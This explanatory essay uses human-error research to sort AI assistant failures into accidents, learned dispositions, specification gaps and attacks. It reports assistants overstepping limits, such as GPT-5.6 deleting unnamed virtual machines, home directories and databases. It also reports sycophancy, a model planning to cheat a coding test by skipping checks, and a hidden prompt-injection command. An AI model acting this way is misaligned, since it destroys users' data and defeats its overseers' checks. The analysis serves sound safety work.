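# Classifying AI assistant failures so that glitches can be told from misalignment

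## Four causes of the same failure and what a classification must do

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to respond to requests in ordinary language. Many assistants can also run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or search the web. Sometimes they do things that neither their developers nor their users wanted. Developers, regulators and researchers have drawn up many schemes for sorting these failures, and cause is the hardest thing to sort them by. Engineers often use "glitch" to mean an accidental malfunction, and "misalignment" to mean that training has left the model with a tendency to act against what people intend. The two call for different repairs, but they can produce the same wrong action, and so can faulty instructions or a deliberate attack. In 2026, the diagnosis of several incidents in cybersecurity tests of AI models changed after the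 first accounts.

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A user has two folders side by side, Reports and Invoices, and asks an assistant to tidy Reports. The assistant removes some duplicate drafts from Reports and then deletes Invoices, which nobody had mentioned.

The deletion may have been a decoding accident, which is roughly what people mean by a glitch. Suppose the assistant was writing a command to delete the duplicates when a fault on the company's servers corrupted the calculation of the next piece of text and put the path to Invoices in the command. Nothing the model had learned favoured that path. The engineers have to fix the serving software, but they don't need to change the model.

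Or suppose the servers worked, but training had rewarded the model for freeing disk space and had never penalised it for deleting too much. The model now tends to delete too much whenever a request mentions tidying. This learned disposition counts as misalignment because it runs against what users intend. Removing it requires changing the model, usually through more training.

The company that offers the assistant might also have given it a standing instruction to remove any file that nobody had opened for a year. The company meant only files in the folder the user names, but didn't say so. Nobody had opened any of the invoices for more than a year, so the instruction covered them. Here the failure comes from a specification gap, a mismatch between what people wanted and what they put into the instructions, written rules or training reward, and someone has to rewrite the instruction to fix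 it.

Finally, Reports might contain a document that the user had downloaded from a stranger, with an instruction in white type on a white page for any AI assistant to delete the neighboring folder. That would be adversarial induction, and the remedy is to block the attacker, for instance by screening documents for hidden commands before the model reads them.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user of the coding assistant Codex reported a real case similar to this one. The user had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory. Codex began deleting the whole C: drive, and the user lost about 700 gigabytes. The account makes the instruction and the damage clear, but they fit at least three of the four causes.

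### How an assistant produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The drawing is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how adventurous it is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

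p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out.

In the folder case, suppose the assistant has written most of a delete command and could plausibly continue the path in three ways. At a temperature of 1, the name of the duplicates folder has a probability of 90%, another subfolder of Reports has 9%, and the two dots that mean "the folder above", from which a command can reach Invoices, have 1%. With the same model, the probability of the two dots, the dangerous continuation, falls to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 7% at a temperature of 2.

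Small probabilities also add up. An assistant that faces 200 such choices, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, has an 87% chance of going wrong at least once. But the 1% came from training, so the border between a decoding accident and a learned disposition is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A continuation with a 1% chance looks like bad luck when it comes up, but if the model gives it a 30% chance whenever a user mentions tidying, the model has a tendency to produce it, even though most runs won't show it. Someone who sees a single deletion can't tell which of these cases it came from.

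Training sets those probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further on examples and feedback. For its recent models OpenAI relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes models learning in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. But when the grader scores bad behaviour highly, training makes that behaviour more likely too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of users who approve of agreeable answers over correct ones, which teaches a model to flatter. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model markedly more flattering.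 OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. So even a developer with full access to a model may struggle to identify which part of training produced a tendency.

Developers also guide models with two kinds of written text. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to state the model's role and rules. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a longer public document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave. Developers can use it in training and in judging the results. Errors in a system prompt take effect quickly and widely. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A developer can correct a system prompt in minutes,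 but fixing a gap in the specification or the reward that shaped training may require a new model. Developers also move safeguards from the prompt into training. OpenAI added prompts telling earlier models to be cautious about overwriting users' data, then trained GPT-5.6 to be cautious and dropped the extra prompts.

Many assistants also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can be evidence of what caused a failure. If the chain of thought in the folder case included "the invoices are old, so removing them will help", a corrupted server would seem an unlikely cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI model whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks. They note that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so a stated reason supports a diagnosis without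 proving it.

### Nearest causes and earlier causes

The four accounts of the deletion can also be parts of one story. The reward for freeing disk space left out what people cared about, which is a specification gap. Training on that reward produced a model that deletes too widely, which is a learned disposition. In this version, the disposition is the proximate cause, the one nearest to the failure, and the reward is a distal cause, an earlier one that led to it. An investigator who names either one gives a true answer.

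Attacks have the same structure, because a successful attack needs both an attacker and a vulnerable model. Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. On OpenAI's test of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive inside search results or the output of other software, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 for robustness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. A hidden line in the Reports folder that would have worked on the older model might fail on the newer one. The deletion can therefore reasonably be attributed both to the attacker and to a weakness in the model that training could have removed.

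Ezell and colleagues build their framework around such chains. They distinguish system factors (training, system prompts and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the assistant encounters) and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the assistant observed, understood, decided or acted. They note that the last term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors come closest to the incident in the chain, and the other factors lead to them. They accept that their categories overlap. A reward function, for example, belongs to the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task, and they advise analysts to file it wherever that best helps to find a fix. This is sensible for a repair team, but it makes statistics inconsistent, since two analysts with different fixes in mind will file the same case differently.

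This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and even entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded that the deletions were most common when users had given the model full access to their machines without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model would try to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and would then delete the real home directory. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake".

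A week earlier, OpenAI had published a different description of destructive behaviour by the same model. In one case from internal use, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. OpenAI classed such behaviour as misalignment and attributed it mainly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading users' instructions too permissively. Its second-highest severity level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

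The two descriptions need not conflict. They may concern different events, or a mix-up over a variable could be the immediate cause of a single event and the model's eagerness and permissiveness the underlying one. But a careful model could also confuse two paths, so linking the mix-up to those traits requires separate evidence. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, includes an entry titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Its machine-written explanation attributes the harm to both the system's "malfunction and misalignment".

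One way to classify failures consistently is to fix in advance how far back the analyst may look for a cause. *Aegis* (2025), a study of failures by AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks over many steps), labels each of 142 failed runs by its first unsuccessful subtask, on the reasoning that one early error, such as fetching the wrong data, spoils every later step. The rule is clear enough for coders to apply, but it looks back no further than the start of the run, so a bad reward or a careless system prompt can never be labelled the root cause.

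### Sorting by harm, by behaviour and by cause

Schemes for classifying failures differ first in what they sort. The most widely used definition of an AI incident is based on harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The loss of Invoices is an incident because it harmed property. If the user had spotted the delete command and cancelled it in time, the event would have been a hazard.

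This definition deliberately covers every cause, which suits governments that want to count harms across countries but gives an engineer little to work with. Two more deletions from 2026 would fall under the same heading as the GPT-5.6 cases. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the first to a collision between variables, and adds that an automatic switch to a different model shortly beforehand may have contributed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the second to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. Both incidents resulted in lost files, but a repair for the first would not have prevented the second.

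A classification by observable behaviour records what the assistant did, for example "deleted files outside the folder the user named". Analysts can get this from the logs, and it narrows the search for a cause. But readers can easily mistake the category itself for a cause, particularly when its name sounds causal. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, has a category called "Intent–Plan Misalignment", which covers an agent that misunderstands what the user wants. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses "misaligned" more broadly, for any system whose traits differ from those that workers would have preferred, such as a system that is too imaginative for its job. An assistant that misread a vague request would be misaligned in both senses, but it might not be misaligned in the narrower sense of having a learned disposition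 to act against what developers or users intend.

Cognitive engineers, who study how people work with complex machines, were classifying human errors by cause decades before AI assistants existed. In machine learning, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) made an early and influential division between intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This division distinguishes one of the four causes in the folder case but groups the other three together.

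### The tests of a classification

Computer security specialists have argued about what makes a good classification since at least the 1990s. One early attempt at shared terms was Howard and Longstaff's 1998 *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*. CTOvision's review of it lists criteria for a sound taxonomy, including that categories be mutually exclusive (no case fits two), exhaustive (every case fits one) and unambiguous. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, written for police and computer emergency teams, adopts mutually exclusive categories as a good practice. But Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, from a European network of such teams, is explicitly not exclusive, and one incident may need several labels.

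The four causes do not pass either test easily. They overlap wherever one cause produced another, so a coder needs a rule about whether to record the proximate cause, the distal causes or both. Some cases also do not clearly fit any of the four. Suppose the assistant wrote a correct command to delete the duplicates, but the ordinary program that passed the command to the operating system dropped the end of the path. The assistant's text was right, so this is not a decoding accident in the strict sense. Such faults are common enough that *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, separates faulty connections with other software, configuration and the user interface from model behaviour in its root-cause categories. Ignorance is also hard to classify. A model that never learned how Windows junctions work will mishandle them consistently,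 which makes the failure a learned disposition, but there would be little use in calling it misalignment.

A further test asks whether different people, given the same case, choose the same label. The raw percentage of agreement flatters a scheme, because coders who guess will sometimes agree. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 failures and decide for each whether the cause was a learned disposition or something else.

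| | Coder B: learned disposition | Coder B: another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: learned disposition | 70 | 10 |
| Coder A: another cause | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 cases, so p_o is 0.80. Each coder chose "learned disposition" 80 times. By chance they would both choose it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and both choose the other label in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80. If both coders had split their labels evenly and still agreed on 80 cases, p_e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the coders, so comparing kappas from two studies can mislead when one cause dominates in one of them.

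Agreement between labels also doesn't show that they are correct. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.928 for labels on more than 3,600 records of failed runs. A language model assigned the labels, and the figure compares them with its own labels from another pass. This is good evidence that the labels are stable, but a model that always mistook specification gaps for dispositions would be just as stable. The benchmark's developers also checked random samples by hand and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement. That is better evidence of correctness, though they give no comparable figure for it.

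To check whether a label names the true cause, an investigator has to ask what would have happened without that cause. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* asks a language model whether an incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the opposite trait. The model's answer is an informed opinion based on news reports. An investigator with access to the assistant could test the question directly by rerunning the tidying request on healthy servers, then with the standing instruction rewritten, then with the downloaded document removed, to see when the deletion stops. This requires records that outsiders seldom have. Ezell and colleagues list the full inputs and outputs, the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed, which is the number that starts off the random draws. Even a perfect rerun can leave two possible causes, because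 if the deletion needed both the hidden line and a model inclined to obey it, removing either one would prevent it.

The last test is whether the label helps anyone choose a remedy, and some schemes exist mainly for this. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process based on their taxonomy, so that engineers building machine-learning systems now work through possible threats before release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each type of failure with a way to detect it and a repair, such as retries and fallback tools when a tool fails, or hard limits when an agent loops.

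Some remedies work without any diagnosis. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex says that the cloud version of OpenAI's coding assistant runs in an isolated container that cannot reach the user's own machine. A similar barrier around Reports would have saved Invoices whichever of the four causes was at work. That is a case for containing failures first and looking for causes later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI responded to the deletions partly in this way, by steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. But an assistant has to be able to change the files it is tidying, so a barrier around Reports would not protect the files inside it, and it would not remove a disposition to delete too much. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an earlier investigation of complaints about Codex, describes a plan to limit the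 damage and also correct the behaviour behind it. When the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which lost work if something interrupted it halfway. OpenAI planned to limit risky sequences of edits within a week, and to train the habit out of future models.

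## How cognitive engineering classifies human error

Psychologists and engineers published the main classifications of human error between 1981 and 2000, drawing on accidents in aircraft, power stations and transport, and on everyday absent-mindedness. Most of them compare what a person intended, what the person did, and what the situation or the rules required. Investigators can often learn what the person did from records or witnesses. Several of the categories also depend on what the person intended, which is harder to establish, for people as well as for AI assistants.

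### Acts that depart from the intention

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an unintended action. He examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. One man who had been dictating for an hour left the room to ask a question, then came back and picked up the telephone handset instead of his microphone. Another person threw a soiled shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room.

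An investigator identifies a slip by asking whether the act matched the intention. Norman studied what can go wrong between an intention and an act, leaving aside errors in choosing goals or solving problems. On his account, schemas control skilled action. Each schema is an organised unit of memory that covers a limited piece of behaviour. The highest-level schema, which he equates with the intention, activates lower-level schemas for the component parts of the action. Each of these starts to run when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and a more strongly activated schema needs a less close match.

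Norman's example is a drive home from work. The intention to go home activates the schemas for steering, braking and following the route, so the driver can think about something else. To stop at the fish store, which is on almost the same route, the driver needs an extra schema that is active at the turning for the store. If that schema has faded by then, the driver follows the usual route home. Norman calls this a capture error, because a better-learned sequence captures the behaviour.

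Slips can also begin earlier, when the intention forms. In a mode error, the person misjudges the state of the situation. In one experimental text editor, someone tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands, which destroyed the whole manuscript and then made the damage impossible to undo. In a description error, the intention is too loosely specified, so the person acts on a similar but wrong object, as with the shirt. Other slips come from faulty triggering, when the right schemas are active but run at the wrong time or get mixed together.

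A 1982 bus crash in Wales shows how the scheme applies to an accident. The psychologist James Reason describes it in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. A double-decker bus lost its top deck under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver had taken a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. He told the inquest that he had not been thinking of the bus as a double-decker. In Norman's terms this is a capture error, because the driver followed a familiar route instead of the one the bus required. It could also be a mode error, because he had lost track of which kind of bus he was driving. Norman expected such overlaps and thought that most slips have several causes.

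According to Reason's chapter, about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, usually something the person has done often and recently in similar surroundings. The chapter traces nearly all error to "under-specification". When inattention, forgetting or ambiguous information leaves a mental process incomplete, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. Different people therefore keep making errors in the same situations. British studies of trains that passed signals at danger found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggests that those signals were hard to see or badly placed.

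### Plans that do not fit the situation

A person can also do exactly what they intended and still fail because the plan was wrong. Reason calls this a mistake. His Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS) separates mistakes from slips with a short series of questions. The investigator first asks whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the event was an involuntary action, not an error. If so, but the actions did not go as planned, it was a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, it was probably a mistake.

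GEMS divides errors further by using three levels of performance that Jens Rasmussen set out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) to describe how people control complex plants. At the skill-based level, behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, a person in a familiar situation applies a stored rule, which may come from experience or from written instructions. Often the person never formulates the goal, because the situation calls up the rule. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal explicitly and work out a plan by trial and error or by reasoning about how the system works.

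Reason placed slips at the skill-based level and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Rule-based mistakes take three forms: misapplying a normally good rule, applying a bad one, or failing to apply a good one. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake, and a junior doctor who doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting makes a knowledge-based one. Any of these errors could give a patient too much of a drug, so it is hard to tell the type of error from the outcome.

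Rasmussen took his main example of an accident from operators' testimony to Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator, Frederick, saw a high reading on a gauge and thought the system contained too much water, when the reactor was losing coolant. He explained that he had interpreted the gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. A colleague, Faust, said the crew was still trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

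According to Rasmussen, the operators treated the gauge as a sign (a cue that calls up a rule) when they needed to use it as a symbol (information for reasoning about the plant). In Reason's terms, Frederick made a rule-based mistake by applying a normally good rule outside its range. Faust was looking for a rule in a situation that called for knowledge-based work. In both cases, the classification depends on whether the plan was adequate, and judging that requires knowing what the plant was doing as well as what the operators thought.

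### Rules that people break knowingly

Reason added violations to his scheme after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, summarises his analysis. During a test, an unintended slip left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise it to the 20% they wanted, and deliberately continued the test in serious breach of the safe operating procedures. They did so partly because they did not really understand the reactor's physics, and partly because they were determined to finish testing a voltage generator, itself meant as a safety device.

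One accident therefore contained a slip, a gap in knowledge and a violation. The decision to continue was a violation because the operators knew the rule and deliberately broke it. Someone who breaks a rule without knowing it has made a different kind of error. However, Reason accepts in his chapter that a failure to follow standard procedures can be both an error and a violation.

People can commit violations without ill will. The motives Darby lists from the book include saving time, seeking excitement and getting round rules that workers find impractical. The benefits are immediate, while the bad consequences are remote and usually never happen. Reason therefore doubted that harsher punishment would help much, and preferred to make procedures workable enough that people gain by following them.

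### What an error looks like and what produced it

In 1993, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel used terms from genetics to separate the appearance of an error from its cause. The phenotype is the way an action visibly departs from the correct plan, and the genotype is the mental process that produced the departure. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) compares Hollnagel's phenotypes with GEMS, a classification of genotypes.

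Hollnagel's scheme has nine basic phenotypes. Four concern starting or finishing an action too early or too late. The other five are omitting an action, jumping forward in the sequence, jumping back, repeating the last action, and inserting an unplanned action. More complex phenotypes, such as reversing two neighbouring steps, are combinations of these. An observer can choose among them by comparing the correct sequence with the actual one, without knowing what the person was thinking.

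The Clapham rail disaster in London shows why it is useful to separate an error's phenotype from its genotype. While rewiring a signal box shortly before the accident, a technician bent old wires back instead of removing them. The phenotype is an omission, because one step of the job was not done. The genotype, in Reason's account, is a bad rule, because the technician habitually did the job this way. But an omission can have many causes. Another technician might have planned to remove the wires and forgotten after an interruption, or knowingly skipped the step to save time. Retraining would suit the technician with the bad habit, while a checklist would suit the one who forgot.

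The two kinds of label are easy to confuse. Hollnagel uses "capture" for a phenotype, in which part of another action sequence appears in the wrong place, while Norman uses it for a cause. Bolton calls the distinctions between the varieties of slip in GEMS "fuzzy" because Reason stated them informally. Engineers have mostly used Hollnagel's phenotypes in software that detects or simulates errors, and GEMS to understand what makes errors likely. Bolton tries to connect the two by finding where a person departed from a formal model of the task and what information they failed to notice there. This works for slips by trained people but helps less where nobody has written down the correct sequence of steps.

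### Causes behind the operator

None of these categories explains why a crew was tired or a procedure was bad. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate effect and usually involve people such as pilots and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers or maintenance staff that may do no harm for years, until a local event combines with them. Reason cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of the total, and of those problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures.

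The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, HFACS, turned this idea into a coding scheme for accident investigators. Shappell and Weigmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, explain that the scheme was needed because human error played a part in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, but most reporting systems were not based on a theory of human error, so their databases gave little help in choosing remedies. The Naval Safety Center's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a guide for US Navy investigators, describes the unsafe acts of an aircrew as only the last in a long series of failures.

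The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has four levels. The first and lowest covers unsafe acts, which are either errors (of decision, skill or perception) or violations (routine or exceptional). The second covers the preconditions for those acts, including fatigue, poor teamwork and the physical and technological surroundings. The third covers unsafe supervision, such as planning an unsuitable operation or failing to correct a known problem. The fourth covers organisational influences, which are resource management, the working climate and the organisation's processes. The version in Chan and Li (2023), *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*, has 18 categories in total. Coders begin with the unsafe act and work upwards.

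One example is the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987, as described in Reason's paper. The crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which Reason calls an oversight, so a coder would probably record a skill-based error at the lowest level. An unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had left the ship nose-down, and these count as physical surroundings at the level above. Management was pressing the crew to meet a strict schedule for docking at Dover, which is an organisational influence. The ship was also short of crew, which could go under supervision, as a badly planned operation, or under the organisation's management of resources. Two careful coders could reasonably disagree, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

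The categories are separated to help people choose remedies. Pounds and Isaac (2002), in *Development of an FAA-EUROCONTROL Technique for the Analysis of Human Error*, note that an unsafe act caused by a memory lapse would probably need a different remedy from one caused by a wilful violation. The US Naval Safety Center concluded from analyses with a forerunner of HFACS that efforts to stop pilots flying serviceable aircraft into the ground should focus on how pilots make decisions.

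### The categories applied to assistants

An obvious way to apply these categories to AI assistants would be to treat a slip as a decoding accident, a rule-based mistake as a learned disposition, and a violation as knowingly disregarding instructions. The case of the assistant that deletes Invoices when asked to tidy Reports, along with a few variants of it, can test this mapping.

| What led to the deletion | Label in the human schemes | Cause among the four |
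|---|---|---|
| A server fault put the wrong path in the command | None; closest to an involuntary action | Decoding accident |
| The model wrote a familiar clean-up command that covers both folders | Slip (capture error) | Learned disposition |
| Training had rewarded freeing disk space | Rule-based mistake | Learned disposition, with a specification gap behind it |
| A standing instruction was too broad | Rule-based mistake, with a latent failure behind it | Specification gap |
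| The model registered that Invoices was off limits and deleted it anyway | Violation | Learned disposition (misalignment) |
| A document contained a hidden command | Slip or mistake; no label for the attacker | Adversarial induction |

Slips are a poor match for decoding accidents. Reason's definition of error, which Darby quotes, excludes failures that come from "the intervention of some chance agency". A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has not made an error. Likewise, when a server fault corrupts a command, the model has not made an error, because the fault bypasses whatever the model had learned, much as a muscle spasm bypasses a person's intentions.

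Human slips usually come from habit, and the closest thing to a habit in a language model is the high probability that training has given to a familiar continuation. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives a familiar but wrong clean-up command a 60% chance and the right one 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the wrong command rises to about 69%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 55%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes this error more common, but it makes an unlucky draw, such as a continuation with a 1% chance, less common. The two failures may look the same in a log, so an engineer who treated both as "slips" and changed the temperature to fix them could make one of them worse.

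Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 deletions "an honest mistake". If the intention was to delete only a temporary directory and not the user's home directory, Reason would call this a slip, because the plan was sound but the act hit the wrong object. That label would not make it a glitch. Sottiaux also said that the deletions were most common under particular settings. Reason's account of slips predicts errors that recur in particular conditions, but a learned disposition would also be expected to produce them. The size of the loss does not help distinguish the two either. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a disastrous error must have been a monumental blunder, when it may have been a commonplace slip.

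Rule-based mistakes correspond better to learned dispositions. Rasmussen describes people's rules as the ones that survived earlier attempts because they worked, and reinforcement learning selects a model's behaviour in a broadly similar way. For example, a model that learns to remove anything that looks unused may score well on most training tasks but wrongly delete old invoices. However, an assistant that correctly follows a bad standing instruction has also applied a bad rule, so the label "rule-based mistake" covers both learned dispositions and specification gaps. Only the higher levels of a scheme like HFACS can separate the two, by recording where the rule came from.

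Those higher levels correspond fairly clearly to an AI company's decisions about training, release dates, system prompts and permissions. The layered framework of Ezell and colleagues is structured similarly. But an airline trains a pilot who already has a mind and habits, whereas a developer's training produces nearly everything the model does. Almost any learned disposition could therefore be classified under organisational influences as well as unsafe acts, and a coder who always looked for the highest cause would attribute everything to the developer.

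The four causes have no separate category for a model that never learned how Windows junctions work. In Reason's scheme, this failure is a knowledge-based mistake, which has its own remedy of supplying the missing knowledge.

Violations are a narrower category than misalignment. For example, GPT-5.6 deleted other virtual machines in place of the ones the user had named. If the model had registered that the permission covered only the named machines, this was a violation, probably of the corner-cutting kind. If it had read the permission as covering any similar machines, it was a mistake. OpenAI's label of misalignment covers both, which is reasonable for a developer that has to retrain the model in either case, but the label doesn't distinguish disregarding an instruction from misunderstanding it.

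### Whether a model has an intention to compare

To tell a slip from a mistake or a violation, an investigator must have evidence of what the person meant to do besides the act itself. Suppose the deletion of Invoices is the only evidence of the assistant's aim. One investigator can say that it was trying to remove duplicates and slipped, another can say that it was trying to free disk space and succeeded, and the evidence is consistent with both explanations.

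The evidence is often weak for people too. Norman analysed only slips that the person or an observer had recorded immediately, and tried to get a record of what the person had been thinking. This is harder after a serious accident. In his notes on GEMS, Chris Johnson lists the "problem of intention" among its outstanding issues and questions whether investigators can expect valid answers from people who feel guilt, fear or anger. The diagnosis of the Welsh bus crash as a capture error depends heavily on what the driver said at the inquest. The wreckage would have looked the same if he had remembered the height of the bus and gambled on getting under the bridge. Rasmussen also held that people cannot describe how they control what they do at the skill-based level, where slips occur.

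The best argument for attributing intentions to a model starts from how little Norman's theory requires. Norman defines an intention as the schema at the top of a hierarchy, which activates the schemas below it. He took part of this account from work on computer systems, and he doesn't mention consciousness in the definition. An assistant that writes "remove the duplicate drafts in Reports" and then issues a series of commands to do it has something that appears to play the same role. The assistant also wrote its plan before the failure, so guilt or fear afterwards can't have influenced it, whereas investigators of human accidents seldom have such a record.

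Rasmussen distinguishes the causes of an event, which work through a system's physical structure, from the reasons for a function, which work through selection by evolution or a designer. Explanations by purpose are therefore as important as causal explanations for man-made systems. This justifies asking what training selected a model to do. It does not show that the model intended anything on a particular occasion, since even a thermostat, which cannot commit a violation, has a purpose in Rasmussen's sense.

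Attribution is uncertain because the plan a model writes may not be what produced the command, a limit of written reasoning that Ezell and colleagues point out. If a model writes that it will remove duplicates while a learned tendency to free disk space drives its choice of commands, an investigator who compares the act with the written plan will find a mismatch and record a slip. The method would then mistake a disposition for an accident, which is more dangerous than the reverse error. There may also be no plan, since an assistant can produce a short command directly, and it isn't clear that anything corresponding to Norman's top-level schema exists separately from the process that chose the tokens.

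We could avoid the problem by using the user's intention in place of the model's and recording how the assistant departed from the request. This is close to Hollnagel's method and needs no theory of the model's mind. But his phenotypes presuppose a known correct sequence of actions, and the request "tidy Reports" does not specify one. The method also classifies every version of the deletion in the table as an unplanned action.

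Intention still seems usable as a hypothesis about what a model will do, if there is evidence beyond the failure itself. For example, an assistant that aimed only to remove duplicates should leave Invoices alone once the paths are clear, whereas one that aimed to free disk space should look for another way to delete the folder when its first command fails. In the virtual machine case, the model met an obstacle and then deleted something else, which suggests persistence towards a goal and is hard to explain as a slip. The accounts of the home-directory deletions contain no comparable detail. Without such evidence, a coder would do better to leave open whether the failure was a slip or a mistake than to infer the intention from the damage.

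### Errors that someone else brings about

Researchers on human error knew that people can lead others into errors on purpose. Reason's chapter describes a children's game in which one player asks questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks for the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk", because the rhymes have primed them for the sound and because the word is strongly associated with "egg". Like the game, a command hidden in a document exploits tendencies that are useful elsewhere, in this case an AI assistant's tendency to follow instructions.

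Reason classifies the game as priming, one of several contextual factors that include interruptions and stress. Norman has a category for slips triggered by external events, which would cover the hidden command about as well. Both schemes classify only what the person who made the error did, and have no label for the player who chose the questions. This omission matters little in a study of absent-mindedness, where the surroundings are rarely hostile.

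HFACS has the same limitation at the level of the organisation. Chan and Li object that all four of its levels lie inside a closed organisational system, so the remedies it suggests tend to be organisational. They are concerned with outside influences such as regulation and professional culture, but an attacker is outside the system too. A coder who applied HFACS to the hidden command in Reports could classify the document as part of the technological environment, the same category as a badly designed display. The company might then improve its document screening, which would be worthwhile, without trying to find out who wrote the command or where else they put it.

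## Whether trained coders agree on the causes of accidents

To code an accident report with HFACS, the four-level scheme that runs from unsafe acts up to organisational influences, a coder decides which events and conditions were causes and then chooses a category for each. Trained coders agreed fairly well in the largest study of categorisation alone, but in the largest study of both steps together, they agreed mainly on which causes had played no part in the accident.

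### Coders who find the causes themselves

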